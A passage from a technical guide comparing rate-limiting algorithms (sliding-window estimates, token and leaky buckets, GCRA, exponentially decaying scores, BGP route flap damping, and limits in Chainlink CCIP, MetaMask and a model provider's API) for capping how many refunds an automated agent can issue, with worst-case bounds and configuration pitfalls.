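The two-counter estimate can allow nearly twice the limit in 24 hours if a burst comes late in the window. If an idle agent gets stuck at 23:30 on Monday and uses up its allowance of 100 refunds, one retry succeeds about every 14.4 minutes after midnight, and by 23:30 on Tuesday it has issued another 97. A fault that begins at noon would lead to 150 refunds in 24 hours, which is also the average for faults that begin at random times and last a full day. The exact log would allow 100 in each case.

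A quick test may not reveal the estimate's worst case. If a tester sends two bursts of 100 requests, one on each side of a boundary, a fixed window lets all 200 through, so its flaw is immediately visible. The estimate would let only 100 or 101 through, which looks almost perfect. To find its worst case, the tester has to send one burst just before the boundary and then keep sending requests for nearly a full window.

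The limits documentation mentions another weakness that such a test might miss. Its windows start at fixed times or at the first request, depending on the storage system, and with two of these systems an attacker may be able to bypass limits during the first window.

### Using more than two counters

ClassDojo suggests tracking shorter intervals for a more accurate count. Under a limit of 100 requests a minute, the limiter could keep a count for every 30 seconds. It would add the current and previous counts in full, and reduce only the oldest count as its interval leaves the one-minute window. In ClassDojo's second case, the limiter would then still block all requests at 1.25 minutes because of the 100 requests at 0.99 minutes.

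This delays the excess without removing it. With hourly counts for the refund agent, 100 refunds at 12:59 on Monday count in full until noon on Tuesday. Between noon and 12:59 their weight falls almost to zero, so the agent can issue nearly 100 more before the first batch is 24 hours old, and the 24-hour total can still approach 200. But no 23-hour stretch can contain more than 100, and the extra refunds come at most an hour earlier than the exact log would allow, which is a much milder fault than the same total spread over the whole day.

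The operator can remove even this excess by counting the oldest hour in full until all of it is more than 24 hours old. The limiter adds up 25 hourly counts and admits a refund only if the total stays within 100. Any 24-hour stretch fits inside those 25 hours, so none can contain more than 100 refunds. However, each refund counts for between 24 and 25 hours, so an agent that has used its allowance may wait up to an hour longer than necessary. For high limits, storing 25 counts takes far less memory than a log.

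An exponential histogram can estimate the count using less memory than the exact log. *Flattened Exponential Histogram for Sliding Window Queries over Data Streams* (2019) describes it as a standard technique for counting events in a sliding window with a guaranteed maximum relative error. A limiter can use that guarantee to enforce a strict limit. If the estimate is never more than 5% below the true count, keeping the estimate at or below 95 keeps the true count at or below 100. The two-counter estimate has no such guarantee, since at the end of a window it can count 100 refunds from the last 24 hours as almost none.

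### API7's measurements of its own gateway

*Improve Rate Limiting Accuracy Across Gateway Instances*, by the API gateway vendor API7, compares fixed and sliding windows in the company's product. Engineers sent 800 requests a second, split evenly between two copies of the gateway. The copies enforced one shared limit but exchanged counts only every 0.2 seconds, so neither copy's count included the requests the other had admitted since the last exchange.

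| Stated limit | Fixed window | Sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 500 requests per second | about 579 a second, 16% over in every window | about 445 a second, roughly 10% under |
| 1,000 requests per 10 seconds | 1,085 to 1,087, about 8.5% over in every window | 8.2% over in the first window, then within 3.5% of the limit; 0.2% over in total |

The fixed window's excess comes mostly from the delay. Each copy handles 400 requests a second, so in 0.2 seconds it can miss about 80 requests that the other has admitted. The counters then reset and the error recurs. The sliding window carries the excess into the next window's estimate, so the limiter admits less there. It also spread the traffic more evenly. With the ten-second limit, the fixed window let its whole allowance through in the first two seconds and nothing for the next eight, while the sliding window settled at about 100 requests a second.

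Delay also explains why the sliding window admitted fewer requests than the one-second limit allowed. Capacity returns continuously as the previous window's count loses weight, but each copy's count is updated only at the next exchange. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a window of one second, much of the capacity goes unused. API7 recommends keeping the delay to about 5% of the window or less.

API7 tested its own product in runs of 30 and 90 seconds, and it describes the results as observations under one particular workload. That workload suits the estimate, because a constant stream of requests soon fills each window evenly, as the formula assumes. The test therefore supports API7's claim that the sliding window stops the error from repeating under steady load, but it did not include an agent that saves its allowance for the end of a window. API7 also warns of a burst that neither kind of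 window prevents. If requests reach every copy of a gateway before the copies first exchange counts, each copy can admit the full limit, so two copies in front of the refund agent could let through 200 refunds at once.

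## Token buckets and leaky buckets that admit or refuse

A token bucket, like the one in Microsoft's toolkit, limits actions without using windows. Each admitted action uses up a token, and tokens come back at the refill rate, r, until the supply reaches the burst size, b.

No timer has to add the tokens. The limiter stores the number of tokens and the time of the last update, and it calculates the refill when the agent next requests a refund:

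```
tokens = min(b, tokens + r * (now - last))
last = now
if tokens >= 1:
    tokens = tokens - 1
    admit the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

The table traces a small bucket with b = 3 and r = 1 per hour, which is full at 09:00.

| Time of request | Tokens after refill | Decision | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 3 | admit | 2 |
| 09:15 | 2.25 | admit | 1.25 |
| 09:30 | 1.5 | admit | 0.5 |
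| 09:45 | 0.75 | refuse | 0.75 |
| 10:00 | 1 | admit | 0 |
| 10:30 | 0.5 | refuse | 0.5 |
| 14:00 | 3 | admit | 2 |

At 09:45 the agent is a quarter of a token short, and 15 minutes later it has enough. By 14:00 the refill would have brought the supply to four tokens, but the bucket holds only three, so the agent loses one. Without that maximum, an idle agent could save up enough tokens for a burst of any size.

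The limiter has to keep fractions of a token. If it rounded down to whole tokens and reset the clock at every request, an agent limited to 100 refunds a day that retried every second would regain about 0.001 tokens between attempts. That rounds to zero, so the agent would never get another refund. Fuchsia's *token_bucket.rs* (2019), part of the networking code of a Google operating system, counts in fractions of a token because, according to its comments, whole-number rounding can push the actual rate far from the intended one under heavy load. Polars' *token_bucket.rs*, from a data-processing library, avoids the problem at refusals by leaving the stored state unchanged, so the time since the last update keeps accumulating.

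### The leaky bucket as a meter

The leaky bucket measures the same thing from the other side. Each admitted action pours one unit of water into a bucket of size b, and the water drains through a hole at rate r. If an action would make the bucket overflow, the limiter refuses it and adds no water:

```
level = max(0, level - r * (now - last))
last = now
if level + 1 <= b:
    level = level + 1
    admit the refund
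else:
    refuse the refund
```

With the same b and r, the two programs make identical decisions, because at every moment

tokens = b − level.

This holds at the start if the token bucket is full and the leaky bucket is empty. Draining preserves it, because over an elapsed time Δ the level falls by rΔ as the tokens rise by rΔ, and the level reaches its minimum of 0 when the tokens reach their maximum of b. The tests are also equivalent, since level + 1 ≤ b is the same condition as tokens ≥ 1. In the trace above, the levels just before each decision are 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 2, 2.5 and 0. At 09:45 another unit would raise the level to 3.25, which exceeds the bucket's capacity.

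Turner's 1986 leaky bucket was a meter of this kind, a counter that rises when a user sends a packet and falls at a set rate. The network discards a packet that takes the counter over a threshold. Berger, Eckberg and colleagues (1990) list three alternatives to the leaky bucket: a "jumping window", a "moving window" and a scheme based on exponential smoothing. The first two correspond to the fixed and sliding windows of today's web APIs.

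Turner's wording leaves open whether discarded packets stay in the count. If they do, retries prolong the lockout, as they do in a log that includes refused attempts. Without an upper limit on the counter, the lockout can last far longer. For example, an hour of retries at four a second adds 14,400 units, which take 144 days to drain at 100 a day. Le Boudec and Thiran rule this out by adding no fluid for a packet that does not conform.

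### Another device with the same name

"Leaky bucket" can also mean a queue, where the actions themselves are the water and are released at a steady rate. If an agent requests 100 refunds at once, a meter with b = 100 lets them all through immediately, while a queue that releases 100 a day releases the last one after almost 24 hours.

The research literature mixes admission control with delay. In *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, Parekh and Gallager (1993) use leaky buckets to control which traffic enters a network, and they divide a packet's total delay into time in the leaky bucket and time in the network. A meter that only admits or refuses causes no delay in the bucket. Anyone who buys or configures a "leaky bucket" limiter should therefore check whether it delays or refuses actions over the limit.

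### Why the worst-case total is b + rT

Le Boudec and Thiran prove the bound using the water level. Let x(t) be the level at time t, after the limiter has handled any request at that moment, and let N(s, t] again be the number of actions it admits after s and up to t.

1. Between s and t, the admitted actions add N(s, t] units of water. The hole removes at most r(t − s), and less if the bucket is dry for part of the time. So x(t) ≥ x(s) + N(s, t] − r(t − s).
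2. The level is never below 0 or above b, so x(s) ≥ 0 and x(t) ≤ b. Putting these into the inequality gives N(s, t] ≤ b + r(t − s).
3. Nothing in the argument depends on when the stretch starts. For a stretch of length T, the total is at most b + rT.
4. An agent can reach this total by waiting until the bucket has drained, taking b actions at once and then taking one more each time a unit of water leaks out.

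To within one action, then,

A(T) = b + rT.

A token bucket with b = 100 and r = 100 per 24 hours can admit up to 104 refunds in an hour and 199 in 24 hours, the same worst case as the two-counter estimate. It therefore fails the strict test, A(W) ≤ L. To pass, a bucket needs b + rW ≤ L, so its refill rate has to be lower than L/W.

The book's Lemma 1.2.2 goes a step further and gives the exact level:

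x(t) = max over s ≤ t of {N(s, t] − r(t − s)}.

Step 1 shows that the level is at least this high for every s. It is no higher, because the two are equal when s is the time the bucket was last empty. The bucket has drained continuously since then, removing exactly r(t − s), so the level equals the number of actions since s minus that amount. The level is therefore the agent's largest excess over the steady rate in any stretch that ends now. A bucket needs no log because storing this one number replaces checking every possible starting time.

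The lemma also shows that a bucket refuses an action only when admitting it would raise the level above b, and so make some stretch contain more than b + r(t − s) actions. The bucket therefore admits every request in a sequence that stays within the bound, which is the second half of the book's Proposition 1.2.3.

Operators can run several buckets on the same agent and admit an action only if every bucket has room. The worst-case total is then the smallest of the individual bounds. ATM networks use one bucket for a connection with a constant bit rate. They use two for a connection with a variable bit rate, one to limit short peaks and the other to limit the long-run average.

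For the refund agent, a second bucket with b = 10 and r = 20 per hour would cut the worst hour from 104 refunds to about 30 without changing the daily maximum. The limiter has to check both buckets before it takes a token from either. Otherwise each refusal by the small bucket would use up a token in the large one.

### GCRA, a bucket stored as one timestamp

In ATM, a customer and a network agreed on a traffic contract. According to the ATM Forum's *ATM User-Network Interface Specification*, the public network was expected to monitor traffic and enforce the contract. ATM did this with a version of the leaky bucket called the generic cell rate algorithm (GCRA). An annex to the ITU's standard for ATM traffic (ITU, 2004) lists two versions of the GCRA, a leaky bucket and a "virtual scheduling algorithm" that works with times instead of levels.

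The scheduling version stores a single value, the theoretical arrival time or TAT, which is when the next action would be due if actions came at an even pace. It has two settings, the ideal spacing I and the tolerance τ, which is how early an action may come. (Le Boudec and Thiran write T for the spacing. Columbia University's *Generic Cell Rate Algorithm* notes that the ATM Forum called it I, which avoids confusion with the T in A(T).) The steps are:

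```
if now < tat - tau:
    refuse the refund
else:
    tat = max(now, tat) + I
    admit the refund
```

The book works through an example with I = 10 and τ = 2, written GCRA(10, 2).

| Arrival | Due (TAT) | Earliest admissible time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | admit |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | admit |
| 18 | 20 | 18 | admit |
| 28 | 30 | 28 | admit |
| 38 | 40 | 38 | admit |
| 48 | 50 | 48 | admit |
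| 57 | 60 | 58 | refuse |

The cell at 18 comes two units early and uses up the whole tolerance. Each of the next three cells arrives 10 units after the one before, so each is also two units early. The cell at 57 is three units early, so the limiter refuses it. The limiter would have accepted its nine-unit gap after an on-time cell, just as it accepted the eight-unit gap before the cell at 18. But earliness accumulates from cell to cell, and the total may not exceed the tolerance.

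In the book's other example, cells arrive at 0, 10, 15, 25 and 35. The limiter refuses the cell at 15, which was due at 20, and leaves the TAT unchanged. The cell at 25 is late, so the next one is due ten units after it, at 35. The book's table lists 30 instead, although its code gives 35. The cell at 35 conforms with either value.

If the limiter added I to the old TAT after a late arrival, unused capacity would carry over without limit. After 30 days without a refund, an agent limited to 100 a day could issue about 3,100 at once.

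The TAT is also the moment when the leaky bucket will next be empty. If each action takes I to drain, the level is (TAT − now)/I whenever the TAT lies in the future, and zero otherwise. GCRA admits an action when TAT − now ≤ τ, so when the level is at most τ/I. The leaky bucket admits one when the level is at most b − 1. The two conditions match if

b = τ/I + 1 and r = 1/I,

which is the book's Corollary 1.2.1. GCRA(10, 2) is therefore a bucket with b = 1.2. The cell at 48 fills it, and by time 57 only 0.9 has drained, leaving a level of 0.3. One more unit would make 1.3.

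For 100 refunds a day with b = 100, I is 1,440/100 = 14.4 minutes and τ is 99 × 14.4 = 1,425.6 minutes. If an idle agent requests refunds in a burst at 09:00, each one moves the TAT 14.4 minutes later. After 99 refunds the TAT is exactly τ ahead of the clock, so the limiter still admits the 100th immediately, but it doesn't admit the 101st until 09:14:24. Setting τ to a full 24 hours would give b = 101.

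Developers should also do this arithmetic in whole seconds, with I = 864 and τ = 85,536. Repeatedly adding 14.4 minutes can introduce a tiny rounding error that causes the limiter to refuse the 100th refund.

GCRA uses half the memory of a bucket that stores a level and a time. It can also return the earliest retry time, TAT − τ, to a refused agent. Once the TAT has passed, the bucket is full of tokens again, so the limiter can delete the entry and create a new one at the next request without changing any decision.

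### Actions of unequal cost

When a bucket counts dollars, with b = $5,000 and r = $5,000 per 24 hours, the limiter admits a refund of cost c if at least c dollars of capacity remain, and then subtracts c. The bound of b + rT still holds, because its proof only adds up water and doesn't require each action to pour in one unit. The actual maximum can be somewhat lower, since large refunds may not fit the remaining capacity exactly. GCRA needs a small change so that an action of cost c moves the TAT by cI and has a tolerance of (b − c)I. An expensive action therefore has to wait for a lower level than a cheap one.

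A refund larger than b can never go through, however long the agent waits. Under the $5,000 bucket, an agent told only "limit reached, try again later" might retry a $6,000 refund forever.

Chainlink, a network that connects blockchains to each other and to outside data, distinguishes the two cases. Its transfer system, CCIP (Cross-Chain Interoperability Protocol), limits how much of a digital currency can move from one blockchain to another. Chainlink's *CCIP v1.6.0 RateLimiter Library API Reference* lists separate errors for a transfer larger than the bucket's capacity and for one that merely exceeds what is left at the moment. With the second error comes a minimum wait. The source code of one Chainlink contract, which Etherscan publishes along with other programs on the Ethereum blockchain, calculates it as

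wait = (cost − tokens left)/r, rounded up to a whole second.

If the refund bucket holds $1,200 and a customer is owed $3,000, the missing $1,800 takes about 8.6 hours to accumulate at $5,000 a day. According to the code comments, this is a lower bound, because other transfers may use the capacity in the meantime. If the agent issues a $50 refund whenever $50 becomes available, the bucket never reaches $3,000 and the customer waits indefinitely. To get large refunds through, a company has to reserve capacity for them or send them to a person.

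The limiter should also reject negative costs. If an agent could record a refund as a cost of −$50, subtracting it would add $50 to the bucket and let the agent spend more. Chainlink's code avoids this by storing amounts in a number type that cannot be negative.

### Whether a bucket starts full or empty

Le Boudec and Thiran's leaky bucket starts empty, which is equivalent to a token bucket that starts full. Their GCRA also starts with all its capacity available, because the TAT starts at zero. A new agent can therefore issue b refunds at once.

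Starting the bucket empty does not change A(T), because the bucket can fill up later and the worst stretch may come then, but it does reduce what an agent can do at the beginning. With r = 100 a day, a new refund agent would wait 14.4 minutes for its first refund and could issue at most 100 in its first 24 hours, compared with 199 if it started full. The operator can also start the bucket with a few tokens, such as ten, to serve the first customers without allowing an initial burst of 100.

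Whether a bucket starts full or empty matters most when new buckets are easy to create. If the stored state does not survive a restart and the bucket starts full, a program that crashes and restarts ten times in an hour could admit more than 1,000 refunds. The same happens if the limit is keyed to the session and the agent can open new sessions. If the bucket starts empty, a restart discards the agent's unused capacity, so honest customers may have to wait after each crash.

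Chainlink's published code starts some buckets full and others empty. When an operator adds a connection to another blockchain, the buckets for that connection start full. But if the operator switches a limit off and on again, its bucket starts empty, because switching the limit off requires a capacity of zero and the code cuts the stored balance down to the new capacity. Raising the capacity of a working bucket adds no tokens either; the bucket has to fill at the refill rate.

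When the refill rate changes, Chainlink credits the time already elapsed at the old rate before applying the new one, while Polars applies the new rate to all the time since the last update. Suppose an operator raises the refund agent's rate from 100 to 400 a day, six hours after the agent emptied its bucket. Chainlink's method would credit 25 refunds for those six hours, and Polars' method would credit 100. Polars accepts the error because the burst size limits it and each change distorts only one interval. Chainlink's method is safer for a bucket that limits payments.

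### Token buckets at a model provider

Anthropic's Claude API documentation, *Rate limits*, describes a token bucket that refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed times. It also warns that 60 requests per minute "might be enforced as 1 request per second", so a short burst can trigger an error. It doesn't specify the burst size. With b = 60 and r = 1 per second, a customer could send about 120 requests in a minute. With b = 1, the most is 60, and even a burst of two fails. An agent that calls the API should therefore be ready for refusals even when it is under the per-minute limit.

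Anthropic also applies several limits at once, and requests count unequally toward them. Each model has separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens. In the lowest standard tier, Claude Opus 5.5 has limits of 4,000 requests and two million input tokens a minute. An agent that sends prompts of 100,000 tokens reaches the input limit after 20 requests, unless the service has cached parts of the prompts, because cached text does not count. The service estimates the input at the start of a request and then corrects the estimate. It counts output as the model produces it.

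In the API's responses, the `retry-after` header gives the number of seconds until the customer can try again. The reset headers give the time when the limit is fully replenished, which corresponds to the TAT in GCRA. An agent that waits for the reset time may wait much longer than it needs to.

Anthropic limits monthly spending with a fixed window instead of a bucket. The cap, $500 in the lowest standard tier, resets at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so a customer in that tier can spend $500 just before the reset and another $500 just after it. Reaching the cap returns the same error type as an empty bucket, but without a `retry-after` header. Automatic retries fail until access resumes, so a client that handles both errors the same way could keep retrying for weeks.

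### Chainlink's limits on token transfers

In CCIP, the "tokens" in a bucket are amounts of real currency. Chainlink's *Rate Limit Management Overview* presents the limits as a way to reduce the damage from unexpected behavior, which is also the reason for limiting a refund agent. According to Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work*, each currency has a separate bucket for each direction on each connected blockchain. A thief who could exploit ten connections at once could therefore take the sum of what ten buckets allow.

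Chainlink's *Common Scenarios* gives sample settings, including a capacity of 20 tokens and a refill of 0.1 tokens per second. An empty bucket refills completely in 200 seconds, so by b + rT it allows up to 380 tokens in an hour and 8,660 in a day. With these settings, the capacity is a poor guide to the possible losses unless someone stops the transfers within minutes.

Another sample shows why operators should compare whole bounds and not just capacities. Chainlink advises setting the outgoing transfer limit slightly below the incoming one, so that the receiving chain can accept whatever the sending chain releases. The sample for a dollar-based currency such as USDC follows this advice for capacity, with 1,000 outgoing and 2,000 incoming, but the outgoing bucket refills at 10 per second and the incoming one at 5. If both chains use these values under steady heavy traffic, the sender's bound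 exceeds the receiver's after 200 seconds. Over a day the bounds are 865,000 and 434,000, so the receiving chain would turn away transfers that the sending chain had already let through. Chainlink says its samples are examples and that operators must recalculate the values.

A receiver can refuse transfers that the sender allowed, even when both have identical limits. A comment in the published code describes two chains, each with a bucket that holds 100 tokens and refills at one per second. The sender moves 100 tokens at time 0 and five more at time 5, which its bucket allows. The system delivers both transfers together at time 6, and the receiver would need a capacity of 105 to accept them. The comment suggests that an extra 5–10% is enough in most cases.

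ATM's tolerance τ served the same purpose. Cells sent at an even pace can bunch up in a queue on the way. Le Boudec and Thiran show that if the delay varies by at most τ, the cells still conform to GCRA with that tolerance. Refund requests can also bunch up, for example when a payment service is down for an hour and then receives the backlog that the agent's own limiter admitted in the meantime. A second limiter at the service needs a larger burst size than the first to let that backlog through.

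Operators can also use a bucket to stop transfers in an emergency. *Common Scenarios* recommends pausing a connection by setting both the capacity and the refill rate to 1, in the currency's smallest unit, so that almost nothing can move. However, the code on Etherscan requires the refill rate to be lower than the capacity, so the recommended pause would fail with an error. A capacity of 2 with a refill rate of 1 would work. Anyone who plans to stop an agent by lowering its limit should test the exact setting before an emergency.

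## How quickly past actions stop counting

A bucket's level measures how much of an agent's past activity still counts against the agent. Every other limiter keeps a similar count, and the algorithms differ mainly in how that count falls. The table shows how many refunds still count at later times if the refund agent issues 100 at noon and none afterward.

| Limiter | How long a refund counts | At once | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 48 hours |
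|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | until midnight | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact log | exactly 24 hours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-counter estimate | in full until midnight, then by a share that shrinks to zero over the next day | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Bucket, r = 100 a day | until it has drained | 100 | 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential decay | by a share that halves every 24 hours | 100 | 84 | 71 | 50 | 25 |
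| Lifetime cap | forever | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each method has a limit of 100, so the number of new refunds it allows is 100 minus the number of past refunds it still counts. At midnight, 12 hours after the burst, the fixed window allows 100 new refunds, the bucket allows 50 and the log allows none.

### Refilling a bucket as a form of decay

Since tokens = b − level, adding a token to a bucket is the same as removing one past action from the count. The level therefore falls continuously at the refill rate, r per hour, however high it is, and reaches zero after level/r hours. At a refill rate of 100 a day, a level of 100 takes 24 hours to drain and a level of 10 takes 2.4 hours.

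How long a refund counts depends on what else is in the bucket. If the oldest refund drains first, a refund added to an empty bucket counts for 14.4 minutes, while one added to 99 others counts for 24 hours. In an exact log, both count for 24 hours. An agent that has issued a refund every 14.4 minutes all day has about 100 refunds in the log but at most one in the bucket. The bucket still has room for a burst of 99, so it can admit 199 refunds in a day.

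### Scores that halve

A limiter with exponential decay keeps a score that falls by half in every period of length h, called the half-life. Each admitted action adds 1, and the score may not exceed a threshold θ:

```
score = score * 0.5 ** ((now - last) / h)
last = now
if score + 1 <= theta:
    score = score + 1
    admit the refund
else:
    refuse the refund
```

This limiter weights actions by their age but needs no log. All past actions lose the same share of their weight in the same time, so the limiter can store one total and shrink that instead of tracking each action. With a half-life of 24 hours, ten refunds made 24 hours ago count as five, so adding 20 made just now gives a score of 25.

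To find the worst-case total, consider how fast the score falls. A score S that halves every h hours is falling at S·ln2/h per hour, where ln2 is about 0.693. The fall is fastest at the threshold, at θ·ln2/h per hour. Over a stretch of length T, decay can therefore remove at most θT·ln2/h from the score. The actions admitted in that time equal the rise in the score plus whatever decay removed, and the score can rise by at most θ. So

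A(T) ≈ θ(1 + T·ln2/h).

An agent reaches this total by starting from a score of zero, taking θ actions at once, and then taking another whenever the score has fallen by 1. With θ = 100 and h = 24 hours, it can issue 100 refunds immediately and about 69 a day after that. If the agent stopped after the first 100, the score would fall by only 50 in the first day, because it falls more slowly as it shrinks. Continuing to act keeps the score near 100, where it falls fastest.

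The formula slightly overestimates the maximum because refunds come in whole numbers. When the score is at 100, it takes 20.9 minutes to drop to 99 and make another refund available. The true maximum in 24 hours is 168 refunds, worth $8,400, while the formula gives 169.

A score that decays by halving also never reaches zero. If the agent issued one refund a month ago, the score is still about one billionth, which is enough that the limiter would refuse the last refund in a burst of 100. Rounding very small scores down to zero fixes this.

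An operator who wants to allow 100 refunds a day over the long run should set the half-life to 24·ln2, or about 16.6 hours, rather than 24 hours. The bound then becomes 100(1 + T/W), the same as for a bucket with b = 100 and r = 100 a day. Both can allow more than 100 refunds in a 24-hour period. With a half-life of 24 hours, strictly preventing this requires a threshold of 59 or less, which limits the agent to an average of about 41 refunds a day.

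### Recovery after a burst

Even when the two bounds are the same, the bucket makes room for new refunds sooner. After a burst of 100 refunds, a bucket that refills at 100 a day has room for 25 more after six hours, 50 after 12 and all 100 after 24. A score with a half-life of 16.6 hours starts falling at the same speed but then slows down, leaving room for 22 refunds after six hours, 39 after 12, 63 after 24 and 95 after three days. With the 24-hour half-life, the score recovers more slowly than the bucket from the start.

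An agent that has been busy for days therefore gets a smaller burst than one that has been idle, which can help restrain an agent that is only slightly too active. fanf notes that both linear and exponential limiters can be slow to restrain such clients. If the refund agent issues five refunds an hour, or 120 a day, the exact log refuses one after 20 hours. The score with a half-life of 16.6 hours takes about 42 hours to reach its threshold, and the bucket takes about five days to fill because its level rises by only 20 a day.

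The difference is greatest when refused attempts count too, because the count can then go far above the limit. An hour of retries at four a second would lock such a bucket for months, but it would keep a score with a 24-hour half-life above 100 for only about seven days. Twice as many retries would add one more day. Exponential decay is therefore better suited to a penalty that grows with every offense.

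### Route flap damping: a penalty with two thresholds

Internet routers have used such a penalty since the 1990s. They use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which blocks of addresses they can reach. A faulty link can make a router repeatedly withdraw and re-announce a route, which engineers call flapping, and each change makes other routers redo their calculations.

Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998), in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, describe a router that keeps a score for each route, adds 1 at every withdrawal and lets the score decay exponentially. When the score passes a cutoff threshold, the router stops using the route until the score falls below a lower reuse threshold. They use exponential decay because it preserves a record of past instability for a fairly long time, and because a router can apply the decay for any elapsed time in a single step when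 the route next changes.

The sample settings have a cutoff of 1.25 and a reuse threshold of 0.5. The half-life is five minutes while a route is reachable and 15 minutes while it isn't. In simulations with these values, routes flapped every two or four minutes for 12 minutes, and the router cut each one off after the second withdrawal. Once the routes were stable, those with the four-minute cycle returned within 9 to 11 minutes, while those with the two-minute cycle stayed out for nearly 15 minutes, the maximum the settings allow.

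A refund limiter could also use two thresholds, suspending the agent when a request would take the score above 100 and restoring it when the score falls to 50. With a half-life of 24 hours, an agent stuck in a loop gets 100 refunds, is suspended for a day, gets 50 more and is suspended for another day. After the first burst, it averages 50 a day instead of 69. But a fraudster who knows the settings can stay just under the cutoff and still get 69 a day, so the reuse threshold restrains faulty agents without lowering A(T).

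The slower decay for unreachable routes is also useful for agents that staff have switched off. Such an agent issues no bad refunds, but that doesn't show that anyone has fixed it. The limiter could let the agent's score fall more slowly, or not at all, until the agent is running again. Villamizar and colleagues recommend clearing the penalty by hand once an operator has corrected a fault.

A decaying penalty can miss slow, regular misbehavior. If a route flaps at a fixed interval p, its score just after each withdrawal approaches

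1/(1 − 2^(−p/h)).

A route's score approaches about 6.3 if it flaps four times per half-life, and 2 if it flaps once per half-life. With a half-life of ten minutes and a cutoff of 2, a route could flap every ten minutes forever without reaching the cutoff.

### How the default settings penalized good routes

In practice, the larger problem was that routers cut off too many routes, and many operators turned damping off. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) explains that the method severely penalized well-connected sites. When many paths lead to a site, a single change produces many update messages, and a router that counts each message may treat an ordinary adjustment as repeated flapping.

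By default, Cisco and Juniper routers add 1,000 to a route's score for each withdrawal, instead of 1. The score halves every 15 minutes, and the route is restored when it falls to 750. Cisco's cutoff is 2,000, so three quick withdrawals, which bring the score to about 3,000, keep the route out for half an hour. Juniper's cutoff is 3,000, but its routers also add 1,000 each time the route comes back, so two quick withdrawals and returns are enough to exceed it.

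The revised standard draws on a week of measurements from 2010, in which 3% of address blocks caused 36% of the messages at one router. The second column below follows from the formula for regular flapping and Cisco's settings.

| Cutoff | Regular flapping that exceeds it | Address blocks cut off | Updates, compared with no damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | more often than every 15 minutes | 43,342 (13.16%) | 53% |
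| 6,000 | more often than every 3.9 minutes | 4,352 (1.32%) | 81% |
| 12,000 | more often than every 1.9 minutes | 720 (0.22%) | 89% |

Pelsser and colleagues recommend a cutoff of at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 for cautious operators. RIPE, a forum of network operators, reports that much higher cutoffs still reduced the volume of updates while suppressing far fewer address blocks. But the 2014 standard advises manufacturers to leave existing defaults alone to avoid breaking working configurations, so operators who want the safer value have to set it themselves.

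Raising the cutoff alone may not be enough. Routers also put a ceiling on the score so that no suspension outlasts a maximum time:

ceiling = reuse threshold × 2^(maximum time / half-life).

The equation in the 1998 standard has a misplaced bracket, but the standard's simulations fit the version above. With the default maximum of 60 minutes, the ceiling is 750 × 2⁴ = 12,000. An operator who raises only the cutoff to 12,000 may therefore switch damping off by accident, because the score can never exceed it. The revised standard also calls for manufacturers to raise a separate built-in maximum to at least 50,000.

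Penalties for agents can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one refund times out and the agent's software records a failed call, a retry and an alert. A limiter that adds a point for each will suspend the agent three times as fast as the operator intended. Outsiders may also be able to add points. According to Pelsser and colleagues, an attacker can fake flapping to get a victim's routes cut off. A fraudster who can trigger penalties against a refund agent could stop it from serving honest customers.

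### MetaMask's streaming permissions

Some spending limits grow over time, but past spending never stops counting against them. MetaMask offers a streaming permission of this kind, as well as permissions that reset every period. In its example, Alice gives Bob a limit that starts at 10 USDC and grows by 0.1 USDC per second to a maximum of 100 USDC.

This sounds like a bucket with a capacity of 100 that refills at 0.1 per second. Such a bucket would let Bob spend up to 8,740 USDC in a day. But MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* defines the maximum as the total amount that the permission can unlock. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* adds that the programs enforcing these limits track cumulative spending under each delegation. The documentation therefore describes a lifetime total. After t seconds, Bob can spend

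min(100, 10 + 0.1t) − the amount he has already spent.

The unlocked amount reaches 100 USDC after 900 seconds (15 minutes). From then on, the permission works only as a lifetime cap, and Bob can spend whatever remains of the 100 USDC at once.

When a streaming allowance is too small, MetaMask advises developers to wait for more to accrue. That works until the stream reaches its maximum, after which an agent that follows the advice will wait forever. Alice then has to create a new delegation that differs from the old one in at least one setting. Identical delegations share a record of past spending, so the new one could otherwise fail at its first use. MetaMask suggests adding a unique value to each delegation. If Alice's software automatically creates a new delegation every day, the lifetime cap becomes a daily limit.

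Leaving out the maximum is riskier because whatever the agent doesn't spend accumulates without limit. MetaMask's Advanced Permissions set no maximum by default. At 0.1 USDC per second, an agent that spends nothing for 30 days can take 259,200 USDC at once.

zlace, zhongfu and edison0xyz (2022), in *ERC-5827*, proposed a spending permission for the Ethereum blockchain that does work like a bucket. The allowance starts full, and after each payment it recovers at a set rate until it reaches its original amount. The proposal has stalled as a draft, but it includes a useful warning: software that doesn't know the standard may mistake the displayed allowance for the most the spender can ever take.

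## Actions over the limit: refuse, delay or stop the agent

The algorithms described so far determine when an agent has reached its limit. What happens to the 101st refund is a separate decision, which affects both how much a fault costs and how well honest customers are served on a busy day.

Refusing an action over the limit is the simplest option. Refusing a refund, for example, leaves nothing to clean up, and the limiter can return a time to try again. But the limiter doesn't keep the refused request, so if neither the agent nor the software around it tries again, the customer never gets the money.

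A limiter with a queue holds any refund over the limit until there is room to send it. During a rush of honest claims, customers wait longer but still get their money. The queue also delays bad refunds but doesn't stop them.

Unlike a counter, a human reviewer can tell refunds for a lost truck from fraudulent ones. But a reviewer who spends two minutes on each refund handles only 30 an hour, while an agent stuck in a loop at four requests a second produces 30 in less than eight seconds. Human approval works for a handful of refunds over the limit, or a single refund too large for the bucket, but not for a loop, because a reviewer with hundreds of near-identical requests may start approving them unread.

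Stopping the agent ends the fault, whereas refusals only slow it down. But a stop also interrupts work unrelated to refunds, such as answering questions about deliveries, and can leave a task half done.

Operators can combine these responses, for instance by queuing a small excess and stopping the agent if the queue gets long.

### The leaky bucket as a queue

Unlike the meter, a leaky bucket used as a queue holds the actions themselves and releases them at even spacing. GCRA needs only a small change to work this way. Instead of admitting an early refund at once, the limiter schedules it for the time when it is due:

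```
start = max(now, tat)
if start - now > max_wait:
    refuse the refund
else:
    tat = start + I
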